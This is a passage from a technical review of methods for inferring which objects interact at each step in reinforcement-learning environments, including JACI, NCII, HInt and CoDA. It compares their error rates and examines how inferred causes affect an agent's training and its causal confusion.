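| Environment | JACI | Gradients | Attention weights | Sampled counterfactuals |
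|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | 3.6 | 8.8 | 48 | 42 |
| Two causes | 2.6 | 27 | 50 | 42 |
| Three causes | 4.5 | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| Three causes that act jointly | 2.0 | 17 | 50 | 44 |
| Chain of causes | 9.3 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| One cause with 20 numbers | 7.7 | 8.0 | 43 | 45 |
| One cause, rarely active | 0.2 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| 2D Pushing | 13 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Mini-Breakout | 3.6 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

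Attention weights and sampled counterfactuals were often little better than guessing, which would be wrong about half the time in most of these environments. JACI had the lowest error in every row, even though Chuck and colleagues gave the other methods the thresholds that worked best for them. Gradients did nearly as well when there was one cause with 20 numbers. The error for gradients in Mini-Breakout was 10 ± 7.1%, so the size of JACI's lead there is uncertain.

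In the chain, one variable influences a second, which influences the outcome. JACI's error was 9.3 ± 7.6%. Chuck and colleagues thought JACI might sometimes identify the first variable instead of the second, but it didn't, and they could not explain the higher error.

When an obstacle in 2D Pushing holds a block completely still, the block behaves just like one that nothing has touched, which makes the causes hard to infer from the outcome.

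The training data were also favourable, because the objects in 2D Pushing and the ball and bricks in Mini-Breakout started from random positions and the agents acted at random. No obstacle stood in the same place throughout training. These results therefore don't show whether JACI can find the right causes in the kind of data that makes policies causally confused.

### When interactions are rare

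The pusher touches the block on fewer than 10% of steps, and in Mini-Breakout interactions occur on fewer than 1%. A method that never reported an interaction would be right on more than 99% of steps in that game. To get an informative score, Chuck and colleagues resampled the test states so that about half contained an interaction. That is a fair way to compare methods, but an agent playing the game would encounter interactions at the original rate.

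Suppose that JACI misses 3.6% of real interactions and falsely reports one on 3.6% of steps without an interaction. If interactions occur on 1% of steps, 10,000 steps contain 100 real interactions, and JACI detects about 96 of them. It also reports about 356 false ones, which is 3.6% of the other 9,900 steps. Only about 21% of its 452 reports are correct. For 2D Pushing, where the error rate is 13% and interactions occur on 10% of steps, the same calculation gives about 43%.

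Misses and false alarms need not be equally common. If JACI missed 7% of the interactions in Mini-Breakout and gave false alarms on only 0.2% of the other steps, its error on a balanced test would still be 3.6%, but about 82% of the interactions it reported would be real. Anyone using the inferred causes therefore needs the false-alarm rate for that environment.

JACI's result in the Random Vectors environment with a rarely active cause is more encouraging. The cause is active less than 10% of the time, and JACI was wrong in only 0.2% of cases. If the cause were active 5% of the time, at least 96% of JACI's detections would be correct, even if every error were a false alarm. But this environment has only one candidate cause and a simple rule for when it acts.

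### Masks that reveal the answer

In JACI, the network h receives the whole state as input, and the network f can distinguish a masked factor from one whose value is zero. The two networks could therefore learn a code in which h computes the outcome and encodes it in the choice of mask, and f decodes it.

In the discrete pusher, h could show no factors when the block stays at 500, only the pusher when the block ends at 501, and only the obstacle when it ends at 502. The network f could then predict every outcome perfectly from which factors are shown, without using either position. Across the 1,002,001 states, this encoding shows only 2,000 factors in total, while the intended masks show at least one in every state. The objective is therefore much lower for the encoding, although it makes the obstacle the only cause whenever the block moves two places.

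In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues found the same problem in methods for explaining classifiers. These methods also train one network to select the important features of an input and another to predict the answer from those features. One of them, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. No pixel contains enough information to identify a digit that accurately, but the second network can infer from the pixel's location which digit the first one recognised.

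They prove that the optimal selector for the training objective never shows more than one feature if the input determines the answer exactly, there are no more possible answers than features, and each extra feature adds to the penalty.

They also prove that the optimal selector omits features whose only role is to decide which other features matter. Their example is a patient with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, means doctors should judge the patient's risk from images of the heart, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. If the first network selects the heart images, the second can infer that the troponin level was abnormal, so the first doesn't need to select the troponin level. In a robot's environment, a switch that determines which of two motors drives a conveyor belt could be missing from the list of causes for the same reason.

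Physical outcomes are harder to encode in a mask. The seven factors in 2D Pushing allow only 128 masks, which is too few to specify an exact position but enough to distinguish a block that moved from one that did not. The low error rates in the tests with known causes also suggest that JACI did not rely heavily on such encoding there. But in an environment where the actual causes are unknown, short masks and accurate predictions would be no evidence against such encoding.

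Jethani and colleagues check for codes with EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random masks. Each feature has a one-half chance of being visible, whatever its value, so the predictor can't learn a code. (De Haan and colleagues' imitation network also used random masks.) In the pusher example, suppose the block ends at 502 with the obstacle at 200. Given only the obstacle, such a predictor would assign 502 a probability of about 0.1%, which exposes the code. Given only the pusher at 500, it would assign 99.8%. Jethani and colleagues also developed REAL-X, which trains the selector with such a predictor from the start.

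Using this approach for actual causes would change what the masks mean. Under FAC, hiding the obstacle means that it is not in the way, because the outcome is independent of the obstacle only in those states. Random masks don't carry this information, so the predictor's output would depend on how often obstacles are in the way. The inferred causes would then depend on frequencies in the training data, as they do with Icard and colleagues' measure of causal strength.

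### Comparing predictions with and without an object

Null Counterfactual Interaction Inference (NCII), a 2025 method by Chuck and colleagues, tests whether removing an object makes the observed outcome less likely. It uses no penalty on mask size and no search over sets of states. A factor counts as a cause if its presence makes the observed outcome more than about 2.7 times as likely (a threshold of 1 on a natural-logarithm scale).

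Suppose the pusher is at 499, the obstacle is at 200, and the model gives the observed outcome, 501, a probability of 0.98 with the obstacle and 0.97 without it. The log probabilities differ by 0.01, so the obstacle is not a cause. If the obstacle is at 501 and the block stays at 500, the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.02. Their logarithms then differ by 3.9, so the obstacle is a cause.

The paper's main formula for this test has the logarithm in the wrong place. The text describes

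log p(with) − log p(without) > ε

but the formula has

log( p(with) − p(without) ) > ε

The difference between two probabilities is never more than 1, so its logarithm is never above 0, and with a threshold of 1 the test as printed could not detect any interaction. For continuous outcomes, the model gives probability densities, which can exceed 1, but the result would then depend on the units of measurement. The comparison appears in a third form in an appendix, with only one of the two logarithms. The description in the text is probably the intended one, since it makes sense and agrees with the paper's discussion of the threshold.

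### Absence as a default

NCII avoids a normality ordering by considering only one alternative, absence, but choosing that alternative is itself a judgement about what to treat as the default. Under this test, a failure to act is never a cause. The flowers would have died without the Queen of England too, so her failure to water them is not a cause of their death, which is the answer most people want. But the test gives the same answer for a neighbour who promised to water them and didn't.

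Absence is a poor default for things that are normally present. A fire would go out without oxygen, so the test counts oxygen as a cause of every fire, a result that Halpern and Hitchcock used normality to avoid. Likewise, at every step the test counts a table as a cause of a block staying in place, because the block would fall without it. This may not matter if the designers leave the table out of the list of factors, but they would then have decided by hand that the table is irrelevant.

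The test also misses the causes of overdetermined outcomes. In the rocket example, NCII would correctly exclude the distant bird, but it would find no cause of the launch, because either thruster is enough on its own. The same would happen if two pushers shoved a block that either could have moved alone.

The formal definition in an appendix to the 2025 paper allows a group of factors to be removed together. Removing both thrusters prevents the launch, so the pair is a cause under that definition, as it is under Halpern's. But the algorithm removes one factor at a time. With ten factors, testing every pair would add 45 comparisons for each outcome, and testing every group would require 1,023 in all.

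### Learning what absence would do

Chuck and colleagues built their version of Random Vectors with different variables in each episode, to show the forward model what happens when objects are absent. They then alternated between training the forward model and training a second network to reproduce the results of the removal test. The second network can infer all the interactions in a state at once, whereas testing every pair of n objects takes about n² comparisons.

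This second network learns from the removal test rather than the forward model's prediction error. Unlike JACI's h, it therefore cannot directly do better on its training objective by encoding the outcome in a mask. But the forward model trains on masks that the second network chooses, so the forward model may still learn to use information from the masks themselves.

Most environments have the same objects in every episode, so Chuck and colleagues simulate absence using a passive model, which, as in their 2023 test, predicts what happens to an object from that object's current state alone. If the passive model predicts well, they assume that nothing else affected the object. They then hide some of the other factors at random and train the forward model to predict the same outcome without them.

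That assumption fails when two influences cancel out. Suppose the pusher is at 499 and an obstacle at 501 stops the push. The block stays at 500, as a passive model would predict, so the method may hide the obstacle and train the forward model to expect the block to stay at 500 without it, when in fact the block would have moved. If the obstacle is at 200 instead, the block moves and the passive model's prediction is wrong, so the method hides nothing.

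In the discrete example, the only training cases with the pusher at 499 and the obstacle hidden are those in which the block did not move. A model that fitted these cases exactly would wrongly predict that removing the obstacle at 501 makes no difference and that removing the one at 200 does. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to detect obstacles, though the effect may be much smaller in practice because real networks also generalise from similar states and later rounds of training use different masks.

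### How accurate NCII is

Chuck and colleagues tested NCII with two network designs, using Random Vectors and four kinds of simulated physical environment. Spriteworld has shapes that collide without friction. In Air Hockey, a robot strikes a puck, in Robosuite a robot arm pushes a block, and in Franka Kitchen an arm opens a microwave. The percentages of wrong answers below are for the more accurate of the two NCII designs, and half of the test cases contain interactions:

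| Environment | NCII | JACI | Gradients | Attention weights | Neural contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Vectors, one cause | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 30.3 |
| Random Vectors, two causes | 1.4 | 2.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 22.1 |
| Random Vectors, six causes | 25.1 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 35.4 | 31.1 |
| Spriteworld, two objects | 4.5 | 15.3 | 13.7 | 28.6 | 25.3 |
| Spriteworld, six objects | 7.4 | 30.6 | 24 | 18.4 | 16.0 |
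| Air Hockey | 11.3 | 16.9 | 47.5 | 39.8 | 14.3 |
| Robosuite | 5.1 | 6.2 | 40.9 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| Franka Kitchen | 7.2 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 21.8 | 39.2 |

NCII clearly outperformed JACI in Spriteworld and Franka Kitchen. With six objects in Spriteworld, JACI did worse than all the other methods, including attention weights, which it had beaten everywhere in 2024. NCII's lead in Robosuite was small. With six causes in Random Vectors, the standard errors were about 5 percentage points, so there is no evidence of a difference between NCII and JACI.

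The high error with six causes may be partly due to the environment, which divides the combined effect of all the causes by their number. Each cause therefore contributes only a sixth of what a single cause would. Removing one then changes the outcome less, and an imperfect model is more likely to miss the difference. An agent in a cluttered room might face a similar problem if many objects each had a small effect.

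Comparing the two papers also shows how much these scores depend on the data and the implementation. With one cause in Random Vectors, attention weights were wrong 48% of the time in the 2024 paper and 4.8% of the time in the 2025 paper. The 2025 dataset had a million states, up from 100,000, which fits Chuck and colleagues' earlier suspicion that their attention networks had too little data. But the later environment also worked slightly differently, so the extra data may not fully explain the improvement.

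In the physical environments, the correct labels are again based on contact between objects. A simulator that reports contacts would score perfectly, so these results measure how well each method detects contact from recorded motion. Some apparent errors may also be reasonable, because a very light touch counts as an interaction even if it hardly moves the object.

Interactions were rarer here than in the 2024 tests, and in many of the environments they occurred on only 0.01% to 0.5% of steps. If NCII missed 5% of real interactions and falsely reported one on 5% of the other steps, about 9% of the interactions it reported would be real at the 0.5% rate and about 0.2% at the 0.01% rate.

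NCII remained accurate when the relationships in Random Vectors were nonlinear, with errors of 0.9% for one cause and 2.3% for two. It did worse with a transformer, an attention-based network, and was wrong 41.3% of the time with six causes. Hiding an object in one attention layer did not stop information about it from reaching later layers. When Chuck and colleagues used images from Spriteworld, NCII's error was 13.9% and JACI's was 18.1%. The simulator had already separated the objects in those images, and the networks also received each object's position and velocity.

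### Interactions in world models

Later work combines finding objects with learning how they interact. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, start from camera images. They use existing vision networks to divide each image into objects, and then learn a graph of which objects interact at each moment. The graph comes either from learned masks or from statistical tests of independence. Leaving out the noise terms, their model of an object i is

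dᵢ′ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σⱼ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

where d stands for properties that change, such as position, c for constant ones, such as mass, and a for the action. The sum includes only the objects that the graph connects to object i at that moment.

Adding separate effects makes the model simpler, but some interactions aren't additive. In the discrete pusher, an unobstructed push from 499 moves the block one place and a push from 500 moves it two. An obstacle at 501 cancels either push, so its effect would have to be −1 in one case and −2 in the other, but f_inter gives the same value for both. The model could fit both cases only by leaving the pusher out of the graph in at least one of them. This is less of a problem if the time steps are short and the state includes the block's velocity, since the pusher can then act on one step and the obstacle on the next.

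*Causal-JEPA* (2026) trains a model to predict hidden objects, so the model must use information about the other objects. It reports particularly large gains on counterfactual questions about scenes with several objects. The paper describes hiding an object as an intervention on the model's internal representation. This differs from intervening on the environment, because a model can easily predict a hidden brake pedal from the brake light even though the light has no effect on the pedal.

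*WhatIf* (2026) builds a separate interaction graph for each action a robot might take. Suppose the robot pushed one object into another, and the question is what would have happened if it had grasped the object instead. The model keeps the same physical state but draws a new graph, in which grasp contacts replace the pushing connection and the collision connection may disappear. Its predictions also use what happened after the robot's actual action, as in Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals. Because the model compares one action with another, it doesn't need to define what it would mean for an object to be absent.

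## What inferred causes have done for policies

Knowing that the pusher moved the block, and that the obstacle did not, helps an agent only if it changes the agent's training. Researchers have used such information to choose training goals, create extra data, guide exploration and remove factors from the state. They have usually measured how fast the agent then learns, which doesn't show whether its policy ignores irrelevant factors.

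### Choosing goals for practice

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives both the state and a goal, such as a target position for a block, and often earns a reward only when the block gets there. An untrained policy almost never succeeds, so it gets almost no feedback. Hindsight relabelling, introduced in 2017, lets the policy learn from its failures. After each episode, the learner stores a copy of the episode in which the goal is wherever the block ended up, so the copy counts as a success.

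Hindsight relabelling works badly when the agent rarely touches the object it has to move. If a robot never reaches a block that it should move across a room, the relabelled goal is the block's starting position, and the relabelled episode rewards the robot for leaving the block alone. That is the right behaviour only when the block is already at its goal, which seldom happens in the real task. In air hockey, a puck that the agent misses ends up at the agent's end of the table, so relabelling rewards missing the puck, although all the real goals are in the other half.

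Chuck and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a filter called HInt (Hindsight Relabeling using Interactions). HInt builds a graph of all the factors at every time step, with an arrow from one factor to another wherever NCII infers an interaction, and an arrow from each factor to itself at the next step. It then searches for a path from one of the agent's actions to the target object. If an action moves the pusher at step 1 and the pusher touches the block at step 5, a path reaches the block from step 6 onwards, and HInt picks the new goal from the block's positions at those steps. An episode without a path gets no relabelled copy, but the original stays in the training data.

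Linking one-step causes into a path can give false credit, as with the railway switch, but this matters less when the path is used only to decide whether to keep an episode. Falsely detected interactions are a bigger problem. If NCII wrongly reported a contact on 1% of steps, independently, a 100-step episode with no contact would have a 63% chance of containing at least one false report. Chuck and colleagues therefore also require a minimum number of interactions. With a minimum of five, the chance would fall to about 0.3%, but the rule might also discard an episode with a single clean hit. In environments with added obstacles, they used a simpler test of whether the object the agent controls most directly interacted with the target.

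The tests of HInt covered three versions each of Spriteworld, Robosuite and Air Hockey, as well as Franka Kitchen, with five training runs per method. HInt was at least as sample-efficient as the other methods, and in the best case it needed about a quarter as much experience. A plot of 3,000 goals from Spriteworld showed that the filter removed trivial ones, where the target had started at the relabelled goal.

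HInt did as well with inferred interactions as with the simulator's true contacts, and sometimes better. Chuck and colleagues suggest that NCII may leave out contacts that barely move the object. Inference did, however, make training slower in hours:

| Environment | Ordinary relabelling | HInt with true contacts | HInt with inferred interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spriteworld | 23.27 | 22.10 | 62.21 |
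| Air Hockey | 4.59 | 4.33 | 12.50 |
| Robosuite | 15.32 | 11.52 | 21.17 |
| Franka Kitchen | 8.45 | 9.26 | 16.68 |

These times are for the same number of training steps. In Spriteworld and Air Hockey, HInt with inferred interactions would have to learn in about 2.7 times fewer steps than ordinary relabelling to finish at the same time. Saving steps would matter more on a real robot, where each step is expensive.

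None of the baselines used the simple rule of keeping an episode only if the target moved. This rule would select many of the same episodes without a causal model when the target is a block that stays still until something pushes it. It wouldn't work in air hockey, because the puck moves whether or not the agent hits it.

### Combining recordings into new data

Pitis and colleagues used inferred causes to make new training data from old, a method they call counterfactual data augmentation (CoDA). If the two-armed robot's arms are too far apart to touch in two recorded transitions, CoDA can combine the left arm from one with the right arm from the other. The resulting transition was never recorded but obeys the same physics.

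The procedure has four steps:

1. Infer a mask for each transition, showing which factors influence which.
2. Divide the factors into groups that do not influence one another.
3. Swap one group between the transitions, including its current values, its part of the action and its next values.
4. Infer a mask for the new combination, and discard it if the groups now interact, for example because the arms would collide.

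CoDA takes the next values from the recordings, so it doesn't have to predict them. With n transitions and m independent groups, there are up to nᵐ combinations. A thousand recorded transitions of the two separate arms could give a million transitions.

Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA on a version of Pong in which the agent learned from a fixed dataset. The three factors were the ball and the two paddles, and the masks came from a learned attention network. These are mean success scores over ten runs, with one generated transition for each real one:

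| Real transitions | Real data only | With predictions from a model | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 |

CoDA helped about as much as doubling the real data. In Spriteworld, it also beat an agent that used the same attention network to predict new transitions. A network may therefore be good enough to show which factors are independent even when its predictions are too poor to train on. CoDA did better still with the true masks. It also roughly doubled sample efficiency on two robot tasks, FetchPush and Slide2. Pitis and colleagues wrote the mask for those tasks by hand, treating objects more than 10 cm apart as independent, so the results are evidence for swapping but not for learned causes.

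Swapping could reduce causal confusion directly, because it breaks correlations between factors that don't interact. Suppose the pusher is at 499 and the obstacle at 200 in half the recordings, and the pusher is at 300 and the obstacle at 700 in the rest. CoDA can produce a case with the pusher at 499 and the obstacle at 700, where a policy that pushes only when the obstacle is at 200 would miss a reward. But swapping can't change the obstacle's position if it is at 200 in every recording.

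CoDA also adds transitions only where groups of factors are independent, so the enlarged dataset has a smaller share of interactions. Pitis and colleagues limited this bias by fixing the ratio of real to swapped data. They suggest that training on unfamiliar combinations could make models more robust, but their experiments measured performance on the original tasks.

*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) applies Seitzer and colleagues' measure of an action's influence to this kind of augmentation. Objects that the agent can't affect at a given moment are natural candidates for swapping. However, an object that the agent can't affect can still affect the outcome, as an obstacle in front of the block does, so a low score for action influence doesn't guarantee that a swap is safe.

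### Guiding exploration

Seitzer and colleagues also used their measure to encourage an agent to visit states where its actions can affect an object. In the pusher example, this would encourage the agent to approach 499 even before it had earned any reward for moving the block. ELDEN infers interactions from the gradients of several forward models and uses them to guide exploration. These interactions can include one object's effect on another. Chuck and colleagues applied their 2023 test, which compares two predictors, to hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a high-level policy chooses among simpler skills.

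In the 2025 experiments by Chuck and colleagues, HInt was at least as sample-efficient as ELDEN, and Seitzer and colleagues' method performed much like ELDEN in the environments where it was tested. Both exploration methods were slower than ordinary relabelling in Spriteworld, taking 40 and 69 hours respectively. But exploration and relabelling solve different problems. HInt can't select an episode in which the agent influenced the target until one has occurred, so an agent might benefit from using both.

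Encouraging influence gives the agent more examples of pushing the block, but if the obstacle never moves, it will be in the same place in every example.

### Removing factors from the policy's input

A policy cannot depend on a factor it never receives. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) introduced CDL, a method that learns a causal graph of the environment and uses it to decide which factors to keep. According to *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), CDL keeps every factor that the action can change, directly or indirectly. It also keeps factors that the action can't change but that alter the action's effects.

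They point out that a self-driving car using CDL would ignore traffic lights, because the car cannot change the lights and the lights do not alter how the car responds to its controls. CDL would keep the dashboard light from the brake example, however, because braking switches it on. Even if the transition graph were correct, the policy would lack information about the traffic lights, which it needs, and would still receive the dashboard light, which may mislead it.

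Wang and colleagues' own method, Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), also learns what affects the reward. For each factor j, it compares a reward prediction from all the inputs x with one that leaves j out, written x₋ⱼ, and keeps the factor if

E[ log( p(r | x) / p(r | x₋ⱼ) ) ] ≥ ε

where r is the reward and ε is a threshold. CBM then adds every factor that can influence the kept ones through the transitions. If the reward includes a penalty for running red lights, CBM keeps the traffic light and drops the dashboard light. Under the assumptions of a theorem that Wang and colleagues borrow from earlier work, a policy that sees only the selected factors can do as well as one that sees everything.

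In robot manipulation and the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, CBM reportedly beat the baselines on every task and learned almost as efficiently as an agent given ideal information about which factors to keep. But the reward test depends on varied data. If touching the coin and reaching the end of a CoinRun level always coincided in training, a model could predict the reward as well with one of them as with both, so the test would score each at zero and reject both. The test is also hard to use in imitation learning, because demonstrations usually contain no rewards from which to learn such a model.

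Like de Haan and colleagues' masks, CBM uses the same factors throughout a task, so it can't stop a policy from misusing a factor that matters only in some states. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) instead groups states by particular factor values. It starts with a property, such as a taxi running out of battery, finds minimal sets of conditions that guarantee it, and merges states that satisfy the same sets.

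Suppose the property for the discrete pusher is that the block moves. One of the most general sets of conditions is that the pusher is at 499 or 500 and the obstacle is below 501. When the pusher is at 499, all obstacle positions from 0 to 500 therefore belong to the same group. A policy that receives only the group as input must respond the same way to an obstacle at 200 as to one at 201.

Schmidt and colleagues obtained small models with near-optimal policies on several standard benchmarks, and found that causes from a small version of a problem often applied to larger versions too. However, their method must first analyse the complete decision process, which has about 8,200 states even in their taxi example on a 10 × 10 grid. Their work shows what one could do with the right causes, but not how a robot would learn them from recordings.

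### Explaining a failure after the fact

Causes can also help engineers find out which decisions led to a bad outcome. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, look for the smallest set of action changes that would have raised an episode's total reward to a chosen level. They write each transition as

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

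where Uₜ contains all the randomness at step t. As in Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals, they use the recorded transition to narrow down Uₜ before changing the action. Combining these answers for every step gives a new decision process for that episode, which they search for the policy with the fewest changes.

The same transition probabilities can fit different counterfactuals. Suppose treatments A and B each have a 50% recovery rate, and a patient who received A died. B would not have saved this patient if the same patients recover on either treatment, but it would have if B works for exactly the patients A fails. The recovery rates are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which one is true.

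Lally and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on each counterfactual probability. Ten states and four actions allow 10⁴⁰ possible functions f, too many to consider directly, so they derive formulas that avoid doing so. The bounds also account for error in transition probabilities estimated from limited data. A change to a sepsis patient's dose counts as a robust solution only if it would have achieved the chosen result under every model within the bounds.

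Without further assumptions, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. One added assumption is that a different action changes the outcome only if it makes some other outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. Under this assumption, the patient who died after treatment A would also have died after treatment B, because B offers no better odds. The assumption is reasonable if the treatments work in similar ways, but it could be wrong if they act on different diseases.

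The result is a list of actions, so it doesn't show which state factor caused the policy's mistake. An engineer could still use the list to choose which steps to examine, then alter the policy's inputs at those steps and see which factor changes its choice. The smallest set of changes also doesn't settle who is responsible when several agents act. If two robots collide and either could have prevented it by waiting, there are two equally small sets of changes, one for each robot.

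### Robustness when factors change

Causal models of an environment's dynamics have provided more direct evidence on irrelevant factors. Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model that divides states and actions into a limited number of groups, each with its own mask. An encoder turns each state and action into a vector and assigns it to the nearest of several learned codes. The code determines the mask A, which says which current factors and actions the model may use to predict each next factor. Training minimises

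−log p̂(s′ | s, a; A) + λ·‖A‖₁

plus terms that keep the codes close to the vectors assigned to them. Here p̂ is the predicted probability of the observed next state, ‖A‖₁ is the number of connections in the mask, and λ is the penalty for each one. Unlike a method that infers a separate mask for every state, this one shows which states share a mask, and an unfamiliar state gets the mask of the group it falls into.

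Hwang and colleagues prove that, for a given grouping, the best masks are the correct local causal graphs if λ is small enough and certain assumptions hold. One assumption, faithfulness, is that every causal connection shows up as a statistical dependence. A brake pedal and a brake light that always agree would violate faithfulness, so the guarantee does not cover the kind of data in which causal confusion is hardest to avoid.

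They report that agents using their model coped better with unseen states and locally spurious correlations than agents using earlier causal and non-causal models. A locally spurious correlation involves a factor that matters in some states but not in the current one. This comparison tests causal confusion more directly than learning speed does, because it measures performance when misleading factors are present. But it compares whole models, so the masks may not explain all of the improvement.

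Other researchers have since used similar tests. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) compares its method with eight others, including that of Hwang and colleagues. In one test environment, Chemical, the state of the objects determines which of several causal graphs applies. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) moves objects in Chemical, and markers in a robot task, to positions the model has never seen. It reports scores above 0.90 on every measure of how well it recovered the causal graphs in three Chemical environments. A policy that uses a good graph may still depend on the wrong factors, which these scores do not measure.

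### Do these failures have a common source?

Chuck and colleagues claimed in 2024 that causal confusion and related failures come from not identifying and exploiting state-specific causes, but the JACI experiments did not test this. HInt uses inferred causes in training, but its experiments measured how quickly the agent learned. HInt's policy still receives the whole state. If a chair stood in the same corner in every episode, relabelling the goals would not change its position, so the policy could still learn to rely on it.

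A correct account of transitions can also leave out a factor that matters for the policy. In the corridor with the key, the agent's next position depends only on its current position and its action. Once the agent has passed the key's location, the key bit affects only the reward at the door. An agent could therefore identify the causes of every change in its position and still ignore the key. Treating the reward as another outcome would help only if the data included visits to the door without the key, which an agent with a settled routine almost never makes.

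Hiding every factor that isn't a cause of the current transition would also hide factors that could matter later. A robot approaching an obstacle has to steer before the obstacle affects its movement, but a mask based on one-step causes would hide the obstacle until the collision. The policy therefore needs to see such factors, even though it can then misuse them.

Hwang and colleagues' own example shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of relevance. A driver should normally obey a traffic signal, but must stop for a pedestrian in the road even if the signal is green. They call the signal locally spurious in that situation. Yet the signal never physically affects the car. The pedestrian's presence changes whether the signal matters to the decision, and a model of the car's movement wouldn't show this.

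The claim is most convincing for an agent that plans. If its models of transitions and rewards are correct and it can search far enough ahead, it will choose well in any state, including those where the chair has moved. A policy network that trains on examples can still learn a shortcut, even if the examples come from a perfect model, unless some of them show the shortcut failing. A perfect model would make those examples easy to generate, but someone would have to decide to vary the chair's position.

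Several remedies worked without explicitly identifying causes. Suau reduced reliance on routine by training on advantages, and Langosco and colleagues made the CoinRun failure less common by moving the coin. Chuck and colleagues could reply that these changes implicitly helped the learner discover the right relationships. That may be true, but this reply makes their claim hard to refute, because any policy that relies on the wrong factor has by definition failed to exploit the right one.

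It would be easier to test the narrower claim that giving a learner the correct causes makes its policy depend less on irrelevant factors. The HInt experiments already have most of what this test needs, including a version with true contacts. They lack only an irrelevant object that stays in one place during training and moves afterwards.
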